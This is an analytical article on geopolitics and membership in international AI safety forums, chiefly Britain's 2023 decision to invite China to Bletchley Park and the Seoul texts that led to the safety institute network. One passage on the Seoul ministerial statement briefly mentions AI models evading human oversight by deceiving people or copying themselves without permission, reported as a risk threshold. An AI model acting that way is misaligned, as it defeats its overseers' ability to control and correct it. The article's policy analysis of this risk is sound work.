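# Geopolitics and membership in international AI safety forums

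## What the forums are and what it would mean for one to be neutral

International AI safety forums are the meetings and standing bodies in which governments, often joined by companies and scientists, discuss the dangers of advanced AI. "Advanced AI", also called "frontier AI", means systems that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. States issued their first joint declaration on the safety of such systems in November 2023. Three years later there were six kinds of forum, with overlapping participants and very different rules for admission.

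The best-known forum is the AI summit series, which governments take turns hosting. It met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, then in Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, New Delhi. Geneva will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the Swiss president as saying that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. The network of AI safety institutes is smaller and more technical. Its members are state bodies that test advanced AI systems and research their risks. Ten founding members launched it in San Francisco in 2024, and its mission statement described them as "technical organisations" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The UK government has since announced that the members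 renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

The United Nations has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for all 193 member states, and a scientific panel whose first report informed the Dialogue's opening session in the summer of 2026. Within about six weeks that summer, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the leaders of the G7 (seven rich democracies) also met with AI executives in Évian, and China was preparing its yearly AI conference in Shanghai. In Shanghai, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China had proposed a year before. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia and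 Pakistan among the signatories.

Governments also talk in pairs. The most important pair here is the United States and China, whose presidents agreed in September 2026 to open a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Scientists also meet without their governments. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Chinese and Western researchers draft and sign consensus statements. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* describes the fifth session. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* traces the idea to the Pugwash Conference, the Cold War meetings of scientists from both blocs that helped prepare several arms control treaties.

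### Why rivals meet, and what divides them

The governments at Bletchley Park gave the basic reason in their declaration: many AI risks are "inherently international in nature, and so are best addressed through international cooperation". MIRI, an American institute that studies AI risk, cites the passage in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). People in one country use systems that a company in another country built, and someone who uses such a system to write malicious code or design a pathogen can do damage far from home. A state with strict rules for its own developers therefore remains exposed to careless developers elsewhere. For much the same reason, the scientists who met in London asked states to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat.

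Few states, though, have much control over the most capable systems. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the United States and China the two leading countries in AI development, and an agreement that leaves out either one leaves much frontier AI development uncovered.

The United States and China are also the states with the most to lose from helping each other. Advanced AI promises economic growth and military power to whoever has the better systems. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that scholars of international relations already study AI's effect on deterrence, the balance of power and arms races. In November 2026, the motives to cooperate and to compete were both evident within days. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the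 two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. On 19 November, President Xi told President Trump that their countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported both the restriction and Xi's remarks in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

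*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists technical and governance standards among the things that Washington and Beijing are fighting over, and this part of the rivalry bears directly on safety forums. A standard way of testing a model is a safety tool, but it can also become a condition that foreign companies must meet before they sell anything, so it matters a good deal who writes it. The same paper is sceptical about diplomacy. It concludes that the United States should put its effort into domestic arrangements, because it is most likely to seize the rare openings for international agreement if it already has a working system at home.

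### How a declaration comes about

Most of these meetings produce a declaration, which a state can endorse without taking on any legal duty. The work happens before the signing, which is usually largely ceremonial. The host government writes a draft, perhaps after listening to companies, academics and campaigners. It circulates the draft to other governments, negotiates the wording with their diplomats, and collects endorsements. A government that still dislikes the result can decline to endorse it, and the host can publish the declaration without that government's endorsement.

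Natorski documents the sequence best for a related series, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 2,000 delegates attended the first, in The Hague in 2023, where experts debated alongside officials. A diplomat told him that the Dutch government had prepared and negotiated the joint text before the summit began. South Korea, the next host, drafted the 2024 text after regional consultations with other states. Companies sign separate statements at such events, as they did at the Seoul AI summit, where they made a business pledge alongside the declarations by leaders and ministers. Natorski concludes that states keep the final say over agenda, negotiation and implementation, however many other people attend.

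The host has an advantage because everyone else reacts to its wording. Because endorsing a text is so easy, a long list of endorsements is weak evidence that the states on it agree about anything difficult. Some of them may have had no part in writing the text. The American declaration on military uses of AI started with 47 endorsing states in 2023 and had 58 by the end of 2024, and the later states endorsed a document that others had launched. Refusals are rarer and more informative, although their meaning is not always obvious.

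### Selective and universal forums

In a selective forum, such as the AI summits or the institute network, a host or core group chooses the members or guests. A universal forum, such as the UN Dialogue, is open to every state. Defenders of the two kinds usually argue over a trade-off that *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) sets out for the summits' organizers.

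Velasco and colleagues argue that small groups can concentrate on one subject and reach concrete results. Large groups have trouble deciding, their agendas spread, and their texts get weaker as the drafters accommodate more interests. The advantage of large groups is legitimacy, by which Velasco and colleagues mean that others widely recognise the forum as fair, representative and entitled to decide. A selective forum is open to the complaint that it is "a small club of rich countries making decisions for the rest of the world". The argument about effectiveness is based mostly on experience with other international institutions, so it is more a reasonable expectation about AI forums than a finding.

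Some figures support the complaint about clubs. According to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), only 7 of the 193 UN member states took part in the seven major AI governance initiatives of recent years, while 118 took part in none, most of them in the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These figures don't distinguish between states that a host turned away, states that nobody invited, and states that had no official to send. A lack of officials can also limit participation in universal forums, even though they are open to every state. Natorski finds that states take part in UN work on AI to very different degrees, partly because some have far more diplomatic capacity than others.

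Many forums are also selective at one stage and open at another. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich market economies, adopted a recommendation on AI that its members' committees had negotiated. Of the 47 parties that now support it, 9 are non-members, including Brazil and Argentina. A host can let many parties attend and endorse but only a few speak or draft, so it helps to ask at which stage a forum is open.

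### Four senses of neutrality

People who call a forum biased can mean at least four things: that it admits the wrong states, that it discusses only what suits some of them, that its declarations are worded unfairly, or that the benefits of its work go to one side. A forum can fail in any of these ways without failing in the others. Much of the argument about neutrality goes wrong because one person is talking about membership and the other about the wording of a declaration.

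A comparison by Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, shows how far admission and text can come apart. They coded fifteen AI governance bodies and documents on two scales. The first is breadth of membership, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to all. The second is orientation, which they calculate from the emphasis that each founding text places on a set of principles:

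orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

| Forum | Breadth | Orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Institute network | 0.25 | −1.0 |
| Bletchley summit | 0.60 | −1.0 |
| UN Dialogue and scientific panel | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| WAICO (as proposed) | 1.00 | +2.0 |

Across the fifteen cases, the bodies that screen members by shared values lean towards rights and safety, while those without such a test give more weight to sovereignty and development. A forum can therefore be open to every state and still favour particular values. The paper presents WAICO as the body that asks no state to subscribe to a political model, but WAICO sits at +2.0 on the paper's scale, as far from the middle as any of the fifteen.

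The numbers need to be read with some care because most of the authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, they finished the draft in June 2026, and they coded WAICO from China's announcements before the organization existed. A more interesting weakness is that the formula counts rights and safety on the same side, so a text about testing models for help with biological weapons moves a forum's score in the same direction as a text about democracy. The index groups safety with liberal values by definition, but whether it belongs there, or is something that states of any political system can want equally, is a large part of what people dispute when they ask if a safety forum is neutral.

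Some forums never claimed to be neutral. In 2020, the founders of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly advanced economies, tied it to its members' shared democratic values. Diplomats call such members like-minded states. One may think this arrangement unwise, but the founders were open about it. A charge of bias is stronger against a forum that claims to be technical or to speak for everyone.

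### What would count as evidence

A host's choice of guests proves very little about whether a forum is neutral. Somebody has to choose them to keep the meeting small, and hosts have ordinary reasons for their choices, such as expertise, regional balance and the hope of finishing with an agreed text. Velasco and colleagues list the "risk of perceived favouritism" among the drawbacks of letting hosts choose. "Perceived" is the right word because outsiders cannot tell favouritism from good judgement when a host publishes no criteria.

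It can also be hard to tell from a guest list whether a host chose states for their capability or their alliances, because both rules would select many of the same states. When Velasco and colleagues applied criteria such as national AI capability and expert talent, they identified sixteen possible core members. China is on the list, but most of the others are the United States and its allies. Better evidence comes from cases where the two rules would lead to different choices, most clearly when a forum bars a state that meets its stated criteria. Even then, the purpose of the meeting matters. Officials may have a security reason to exclude a rival when they compare methods for drawing dangerous abilities out of a model, but that reason would not apply to a general discussion of risk.

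A summit agenda can serve the host's interests without taking sides. Velasco and colleagues observe that the main focus of each summit has largely followed the host's national priorities, but a host that wants to talk about jobs or start-ups may not be serving any bloc. Stronger evidence of taking sides would be a host dropping a risk that scientists from many countries take seriously and that its own companies or allies would find awkward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) provides an outside standard for judging this, though an imperfect one because governments helped choose its advisory panel. The panel's members were nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, including China, and it gives technical feedback without endorsing any policy.

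If a government refuses to endorse a text because it objects to something unrelated to safety, that is evidence that the text is political, but the refusal may instead reflect the government's own politics. Natorski describes how Russia and Iran fought the draft of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics because they wanted states to keep control of regulation, while mostly Western governments wanted a multilateral approach. One could blame either the drafters or the objectors for that dispute. To decide, one would need to see the disputed wording and know something about which other governments accepted it. A government's public reason for objecting also may not be its real one.

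Gains are the hardest to judge, because even a fair forum would probably benefit some countries more than others. Countries with large AI companies will get more out of shared testing methods than countries with none. It matters more whether outsiders can use the results. The institute network has published its best-practice document, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* notes. A laboratory in a non-member state can therefore read the document, though its staff had no part in the discussion that produced it. The case that a forum is biased would be much stronger if members withheld results that carried no security risk, or made their shared methods a condition of market access for companies whose governments had no say in those methods.

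## Bletchley Park 2023: the decision to invite China

The first AI summit met at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The British government chose the guests and the subject, the safety of frontier AI, including its misuse for biological or cyber attacks. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak also wanted to establish Britain as a leader in AI governance. He could hardly claim to have gathered the leading AI powers without China, but several allied governments and part of his own party did not want it there. His government took more than three months to confirm an invitation, and even then it had not decided how much of the event Chinese officials would attend.

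### From "like-minded countries" to an invitation

The UK government's first statements left it unclear whether China would be invited. In its announcement of 7 June 2023, the government promised to bring together "key countries", which would presumably include China, but Downing Street, the prime minister's office, called the summit an opportunity for "like-minded countries", which presumably would not. According to City A.M.'s *Sunak in DC*, Sunak's spokesman denied that this meant an alliance against China and Russia.

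The Independent reported that some senior Conservative MPs, including Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the Commons defence committee, urged Sunak to invite China. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, held a small expert workshop on the summit, without government involvement. In *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, Garfinkel and Heim report that several attendees saw a "unique and fleeting opportunity" to include China, because the OECD, the G7 and American-led meetings would leave it out by default. One attendee opposed an invitation.

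Allied governments were harder to persuade. In August the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, citing Japanese and British government sources, reported that Japan had told Britain it would not support inviting China. Global Times, relaying the report, said Japan wanted the G7 to reach its own consensus on AI before China joined any top-level discussion. G7 leaders had launched a process on generative AI in Hiroshima that May, and Japan hoped to lead it, so it had its own interest in the G7 going first. Air Street Press, a venture investor's publication, reported that the EU and the United States also objected. It cited a press report that China would probably attend "in some capacity", perhaps on the sidelines. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, argued that it would be ludicrous for a delegation to travel to Britain and wait for like-minded countries to decide things. These are second-hand accounts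 of private diplomacy, and they may all go back to the same few press reports.

Foreign Secretary James Cleverly confirmed the invitation on 19 September. The timing was awkward because news had just broken that a parliamentary researcher had been arrested on suspicion of spying for China, which the researcher denied. Cleverly argued that Britain could not protect its own public from AI if it excluded a leading AI nation. Reporters asked whether China now counted as like-minded. According to *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (Hughes, 2023), Sunak's spokesman replied that China was an authoritarian country and "a significant challenge", and that Britain should engage with it only when this served the British public. The government had in effect begun to admit countries for their importance in AI rather than for shared values.

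Sunak's representatives were still discussing China's role with Beijing, and The Guardian reported that he was considering excluding Chinese officials from half the summit for fear of spying. Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023) carried the report along with angry reactions from Chinese academics.

Conservative critics continued to object. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, had already told the Daily Mail that China was not part of the "free world" and that "engaging with them only makes us look weak", according to HuffPost UK. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, made the best-known protest in a letter that became public on 26 October. She wrote that Beijing saw AI "as a means of state control and a tool for national security", and that no reasonable person could expect it to keep to anything agreed at the summit. City A.M.'s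 *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules* quotes the letter at length. Truss recalled the government's 2020 decision to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G networks, and asked Sunak to apply the same caution and withdraw the invitation.

Sunak answered his critics in a speech at the Royal Society that day. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* (2023) reports that he called inviting China "the right thing to do" and said no serious AI strategy was possible without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. His deputy, Oliver Dowden, announced that Beijing had accepted. But according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023), Sunak said he could not be completely certain that anyone would come. The United States had tightened its controls on selling advanced AI chips to China nine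 days earlier, and Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) suggested that Beijing was leaving itself room to withdraw at the last minute.

### What the Chinese delegation attended

China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. He took part fully on the first day and shared the stage at the opening plenary with the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. Wu said China was willing to communicate more about AI safety and help build an international framework for governing AI. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reports that his delegation also asked for developing countries to have more of a say.

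Wu made two more pointed remarks in his speech. He called for developers to release AI technology to the public on open-source terms, and he said that "all nations have the right to develop and use artificial intelligence technology". Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a military think tank, explained both remarks in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023). China benefits from the open release of models, while some people in the West had begun to worry that open release makes misuse easier. Drexel took the remark about rights as an allusion to the American chip controls. Wu raised these two Chinese grievances politely, and the declaration still went through that day.

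Accounts differ on whether China took part in the second day. The British government described Thursday's meeting, which Sunak chaired, as "a small group of like-minded senior representatives from governments around the world". Wu appeared in none of the public events, handshakes or group photographs, and a journalist asked Sunak why he had excluded China. On Friday the Chinese science ministry said that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on Thursday. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reports that the British government would not comment. Horsfall writes in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat* that Chinese officials came on both days but were not invited to one public meeting on the safety and security risks of AI. Most likely, Wu attended some meeting on Thursday and Britain kept him out of public view.

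The session on testing AI models is easier to reconstruct because the chair published a list of participants. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten companies, the EU and ten countries (the G7 members, Australia, South Korea and Singapore). China is not on the list, nor are seventeen other countries that had endorsed the declaration the day before.

The participants said their purpose was to bring together governments and the "actors developing AI within their countries". By that standard China belonged in the session. Chinese companies had launched at least 130 large language models by then, about 40 percent of the world total against 50 percent for the United States, according to figures from the brokerage CLSA that Global Times took from Reuters. No other absent country could have had a share close to that. The participants also wrote that governments would work with others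 that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", so they applied a political criterion as well as a technical one. Since the AI tests were to cover "critical national security" risks, they had a plausible security reason for leaving out a rival.

Reuters says that China "did not agree" to the text on testing, and that the science ministry declined to explain why. China may have refused the text, or it may never have had the chance to endorse it. Dowden's remarks to Bloomberg TV that week suggest the latter. He said that like-minded countries would work together in some sessions, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join". Reuters also mentions a more mundane explanation for the missing handshakes, that Wu was junior to the others present on the second day.

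### The declaration and who endorsed it

Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November. They included the United States and China, most of the larger European states, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and two Latin American countries (Brazil and Chile). Russia was not among them. New Zealand added its name in October 2024, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). No government that attended is known to have refused.

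The governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the danger that people might lose control of a system whose aims differ from their own. They wrote that developers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. The governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies in response.

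A Chinese vice-minister could endorse the Bletchley Declaration partly because of what the drafters left out. The text refers to human rights and fundamental freedoms but not to democracy. It twice allows countries to differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", once on how they classify risks and once on their policies in general. It also covers the digital divide and help for developing countries, which was one of the Chinese delegation's themes. It does not mention open-source release or a right to develop AI. The wording does not obviously favour one side, but it requires very little of any government because it lets each follow its own laws.

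Sunak told reporters that some people had said he should not invite China and others that he would never reach an agreement with it. "Both were wrong", he said. China agreed to the declaration but not to the statement on testing, which held most of the practical plans. The governments in the testing session intended to work towards common testing methods and eventually common standards, exchange staff, and share evaluation results where they could do so securely. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute as its own contribution. The only scientific product meant for the whole group was a report on the state of the science, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

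### Whether AI safety needs China

The main argument for inviting China was that AI risks cross borders, so every country able to build dangerous AI has to take part in making it safe. Garfinkel and Heim added that export controls on chips would probably only delay China's ability to build high-risk models. The argument concerned China's future capabilities. In 2023, Jeffrey Ding, a specialist on Chinese technology, told Henshall that the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot still lagged behind ChatGPT, sometimes even in Chinese. But Garfinkel and Heim feared that a later invitation would achieve less, because Chinese policy was still taking shape and would soon lose its "plasticity".

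The opponents' best answer was that Beijing means something different by safety. Air Street Press quotes Matt Sheehan, a China scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, who found that the overriding goal of Chinese AI regulation was to make the technology serve the Communist Party's agenda, above all control of information. The Chinese rules on generative AI require content to reflect "Socialist Core Values". The state sets limits for private companies, but the authorities in Xinjiang have used AI to repress the Uyghur population. Air Street Press also notes that Chinese officials covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for four months and suppressed doctors' early warnings about Covid-19. This last point may be the most serious for AI safety, because other countries need to know about accidents to prepare for them.

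The declaration avoids part of this objection by defining the danger as cyberattacks, biological misuse and loss of control. A government that censors chatbots has as much reason as any other to fear a terrorist with a pathogen. *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) makes this argument and calls the invitation politically hard "but ultimately correct". It notes that in the following year senior Chinese officials, including Premier Li Qiang, called for measures to prevent loss of human control. A major Communist Party policy document also backed a body to oversee AI safety.

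It is doubtful how much credit Britain can take for this. Chinese academics had signed a public statement on AI risk before the workshop met, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese academics co-authored a call for tighter regulation a week before the summit. Drexel suspected that officials had cleared that paper in advance, and he thought Beijing might join safety talks partly to gain time for its own developers. The worry about cover-ups remains untested, because nobody at Bletchley promised to report an accident.

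Even a sincere fear of AI might not lead to cooperation. Drexel told Henshall that American diplomats constantly complain that when they try to treat a common problem such as climate change or space debris separately, China subordinates it to the wider contest with the United States. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, replied by citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which Washington and Moscow supported while they were on bad terms. The comparison supports him only in part, because that treaty was mainly a way of keeping nuclear weapons from other states. It is a better precedent for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists than for asking the two leading developers to restrain themselves.

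### A rival forum, or a subverted one

Supporters of the invitation also warned that China would not follow rules that others wrote without it. Garfinkel and Heim thought China was more likely to adopt a framework it could see itself as having helped create. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, told The National (2023) that a summit without China "may make things worse", because Beijing might conclude that the West was trying to turn AI into a weapon against it.

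China attended the Bletchley summit but still built its own forums. Xi Jinping presented a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before the summit, the day after the United States tightened its chip controls, and WAICO followed in 2026. At that year's Shanghai conference, he was still asking countries to oppose "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI, according to Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026). Inviting China to one summit was clearly not enough to prevent a rival forum, and the chip controls probably mattered more to Beijing than any invitation. But Garfinkel and Heim had argued that China should help write the rules. Britain let it endorse a statement of principles but left it out of the session that planned shared testing standards, so their prediction was never properly tested.

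The opposite fear was that China would join a forum to reshape it in its own interests. Air Street Press makes this case most fully, with examples from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that sets technical standards for communications. China tried to move authority over internet standards to the ITU, where only states negotiate. The Chinese company Huawei promoted a new internet protocol there that would let network operators see and block what people send. Chinese delegates from companies had to take their phones into the voting booth to prove they had voted as instructed. At the first World Internet Conference, which China hosted, the organizers slipped a draft communiqué under delegates' hotel doors after midnight and gave them until 8am to suggest changes.

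No one has reported anything similar at Bletchley. The Guardian had seen an early draft with the phrase "catastrophic harm", according to Global Times, and the word "catastrophic" survived into the final text, so the need for Chinese agreement did not remove the strongest word about risk. This is only mildly reassuring, because the summit held no votes and set no standards, which left little worth capturing. The ITU is a better guide to what might happen in a permanent body with real powers. However, Air Street Press concedes that many of China's efforts to bend international bodies to its will had so far failed because democracies rallied to block them. That supports democracies preparing well for meetings as much as it supports excluding China. The midnight communiqué shows how much power a host has over the text, and Britain was the host in 2023.

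Truss predicted that China would not keep its word, but the declaration contains no commitments precise enough to test this. Horsfall grants that she "may well be" right but defends the invitation as a way to start building agreement about the risks.

### Candour, side meetings and their price

The government also argued that China's presence posed little risk, because no secrets would be shared at the summit. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, said in an interview for City A.M.'s *UK minister* that the summit would deal with safety and "absolutely not" with innovations in AI, which Britain would not want to share with anyone but its allies.

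Garfinkel and Heim list drawbacks of inviting China that are unrelated to secrets. Other states and organisations might be less keen to attend. Participants might disagree more, and the summit might achieve less. They might also avoid some important topics, or discuss them less freely, with Chinese representatives present. Garfinkel and Heim argue that smaller side meetings, at the summit or elsewhere, would partly solve these problems. They still expect some trade-off, and suggest asking the other likely guests how much they would mind.

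Britain adopted roughly this solution on the second day, and by the host's own standards it worked. The allies discussed testing, the companies took part, and the declaration with China's name on it was already public. Camrose's distinction between safety and innovation proved less useful, because testing whether a model can help with biological weapons is both safety work and sensitive. Singer wants more engagement but warns that technical exchanges on safety could accidentally improve China's AI capabilities. China's presence at the first day's discussion did little harm, largely because the participants kept to generalities.

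The arrangement also undercut another of Camrose's arguments. He had told City A.M. that the world could not have "a Chinese method" of ensuring safety and a different one everywhere else, because "That would not be safe". The second-day group then set out to develop common testing methods without China. Side meetings protect candour well enough on subjects that the larger group does not need to share, but those excluded from work on testing methods will have to develop their own. The British government may have judged, perhaps correctly, that trust was too low for anything else in 2023. Even so, the decision to invite China settled less than the public argument suggested.

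### Absent guests and borrowed prestige

The fear that other guests would stay away mostly did not come true. Japan, the United States and the EU all attended despite their reported objections, with Vice President Kamala Harris and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen leading the American and European delegations. President Biden and President Macron did not come, and British newspapers treated this as a snub. Global Times and Chatham House both discussed the leaders' absence, but neither connected it with China. The plan for separate sessions may have helped persuade the allies to attend, though none of them has said so.

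Critics had a stronger case about prestige. Duncan Smith complained that engagement made Britain look weak, and the Chinese state press tried to present the invitation that way. Global Times ran a headline saying the invitation showed China's "indispensable significance", and quoted Shen Yi of Fudan University, who thought the summit might lose all significance if China stayed away. But Britain wanted prestige too. Shen noted that Sunak saw the summit as a showcase for Britain's international status, and Chatham House expected a Chinese delegation to help him, particularly with several G7 leaders missing. The British also limited how much standing Wu could gain by keeping him out of the photographs on the second day, and it is hard to name any harm that followed from what he did gain.

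### Complaints about the "small circle" and about the companies

Two groups of critics thought the summit was too exclusive, for unrelated reasons. One group was Chinese commentators, who were positive at first. In August, Cui Hongjian of the China Institute of International Studies welcomed Britain's interest in inviting China as a way to improve relations. By 31 October, after reports of a partial ban, Chinese commentary had become critical. Qin An, an expert on cyber security governance, told Global Times that the "like-minded" countries were following the American approach of excluding China and forming a "small circle" of core allies. Global Times described the whole agenda as tinged with exclusiveness.

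These are state media, and they wanted to present China as both indispensable to the summit and shut out of it. Qin was still more or less right about the testing session, whose government participants were the G7 and a few of its partners. But the charge doesn't fit the first day well, because China spoke in the opening plenary and endorsed the same text as everyone else, and the guests included many countries that belong to no American alliance.

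British critics objected that the government had favoured technology companies over the people AI affects. Stephanie Hare, writing in RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, found civil society "noticeably absent" from the guest list. She said it lacked labour unions, human rights and civil liberties groups, children's rights organisations and environmental groups, as well as people from fields such as policing, health care and financial services, where she thought AI was already doing some of its greatest harm. A critic quoted by PoliticsHome said that the government was "allowing businesses who create and profit from AI systems to set the UK's agenda". Alex Davies-Jones, a shadow minister, had warned in July that big companies would dictate the rules in their own favour.

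Before the summit, the government held four official events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the trade body techUK and the Alan Turing Institute, and it told the UK Parliament that it had gathered views from hundreds of British stakeholders. Chatham House, unlike Hare, mentions "a select group of civil society" among the guests. Camrose said he would hate to see the big laboratories capture the regulators, but that companies with frontier models had to be part of the discussion.

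Nobody can test a model without the cooperation of the company that owns it, which explains why the companies were there but not why other groups were missing. The list for the testing session includes ten companies, none of them Chinese, and no union or campaign group. Much of this imbalance came from the government's choice of subject. The meeting was about the next generation of models, so it needed their developers. A meeting about automated decisions in hiring or policing would have needed workers and people whom the police had wrongly flagged. The declaration mentions fairness, bias and privacy, but mostly as matters for other international efforts, and its agenda for future cooperation deals with frontier risk.

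## The network of AI safety institutes: a technical body without China

Within about a year of Bletchley, the countries that had discussed model testing without China turned their session into a standing body. They took the first step at the next AI summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. China took part in only some of that summit's meetings, and its government signed none of the three texts that matter most here.

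### Three texts from Seoul

| Text | Who joined | China's part | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent on AI safety science | Ten states and the EU | None | Build a network among safety institutes |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at first | One company, Zhipu AI | Publish safety frameworks |
| Ministerial statement | 27 states and the EU | Joined the talks, did not endorse | Work out thresholds for severe risk |

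On the first day, Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, hosted a video meeting of the leaders. *Safety institutes to form 'international network' to boost AI research and tests* (Landi, 2024) reports that China had no representative in that meeting, although British officials said that the Chinese government was taking part in the wider summit. The leaders issued the statement of intent, declaring a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They said only that their cooperation "may include" sharing information about the capabilities and risks of models, monitoring safety incidents and building evaluations together.

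The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) names Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with the EU. The same ten countries had joined the testing session at Bletchley, which the leaders mention in the statement's opening sentence. At the time of Bletchley, only Britain and the United States had announced safety institutes. The group was therefore older than most of the institutes it was supposed to connect, which matters for explaining why China was missing.

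The ministers who met on the second day were a much more varied group. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Nigeria and Mexico among those that endorsed their statement. China attended in person and discussed AI safety but did not endorse the statement. Brazil, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, is also missing from the list.

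British officials praised China's engagement and gave no reason for its decision. The ministers went further than the Bletchley governments. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to propose thresholds for such risks before the Paris summit. They also accepted a growing role in promoting outside evaluations of models built in their own countries, and planned to share test datasets through their safety institutes "or other relevant institutions". Beijing may have disliked any of this, or the references to human rights law and "shared values", although the Bletchley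 Declaration had also mentioned human rights and Saudi Arabia accepted the Seoul wording. China's absence from this list differs from its absence from the leaders' statement because China attended the ministers' meeting.

Chinese companies were less reluctant than their government. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the sixteen original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, which also included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their models. According to the UK government, they also promised that in extreme cases they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined just before the Paris summit in February 2025.

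By then China had its own commitments, issued by an industry alliance under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and signed by seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the language similar to that of the Seoul commitments. Both sets include promises to red-team for severe threats (attack one's own system to find its weaknesses) and to be open about what models can and cannot do. On paper, leading Chinese developers accepted much the same duties as their American competitors, through a body that answered to Beijing. In practice, only three companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) were known to have published a framework by the autumn of 2024, and all three were Western.

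### The launch in San Francisco

The American government led the next stage, with Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announcing in September 2024 who would attend the network's first meeting. *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the new group added Kenya to the Seoul group and dropped Germany and Italy, which would take part only through the EU. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

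The International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. Its mission statement sets out four kinds of work for members: researching the risks of advanced AI, developing common practices for testing it, finding shared ways to interpret the results, and helping countries at all levels of development take part. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists the three subjects they chose to start with: the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models (large general-purpose models), and risk assessment for advanced systems.

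The members called themselves technical organisations, which was a fair description of their work. Nobody at the meeting was negotiating a treaty. Adan, Guest and Araujo, in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, expected mostly scientific and technical staff to attend, with few diplomats or national leaders. TIME reported that experts from government, industry, universities and civil society attended.

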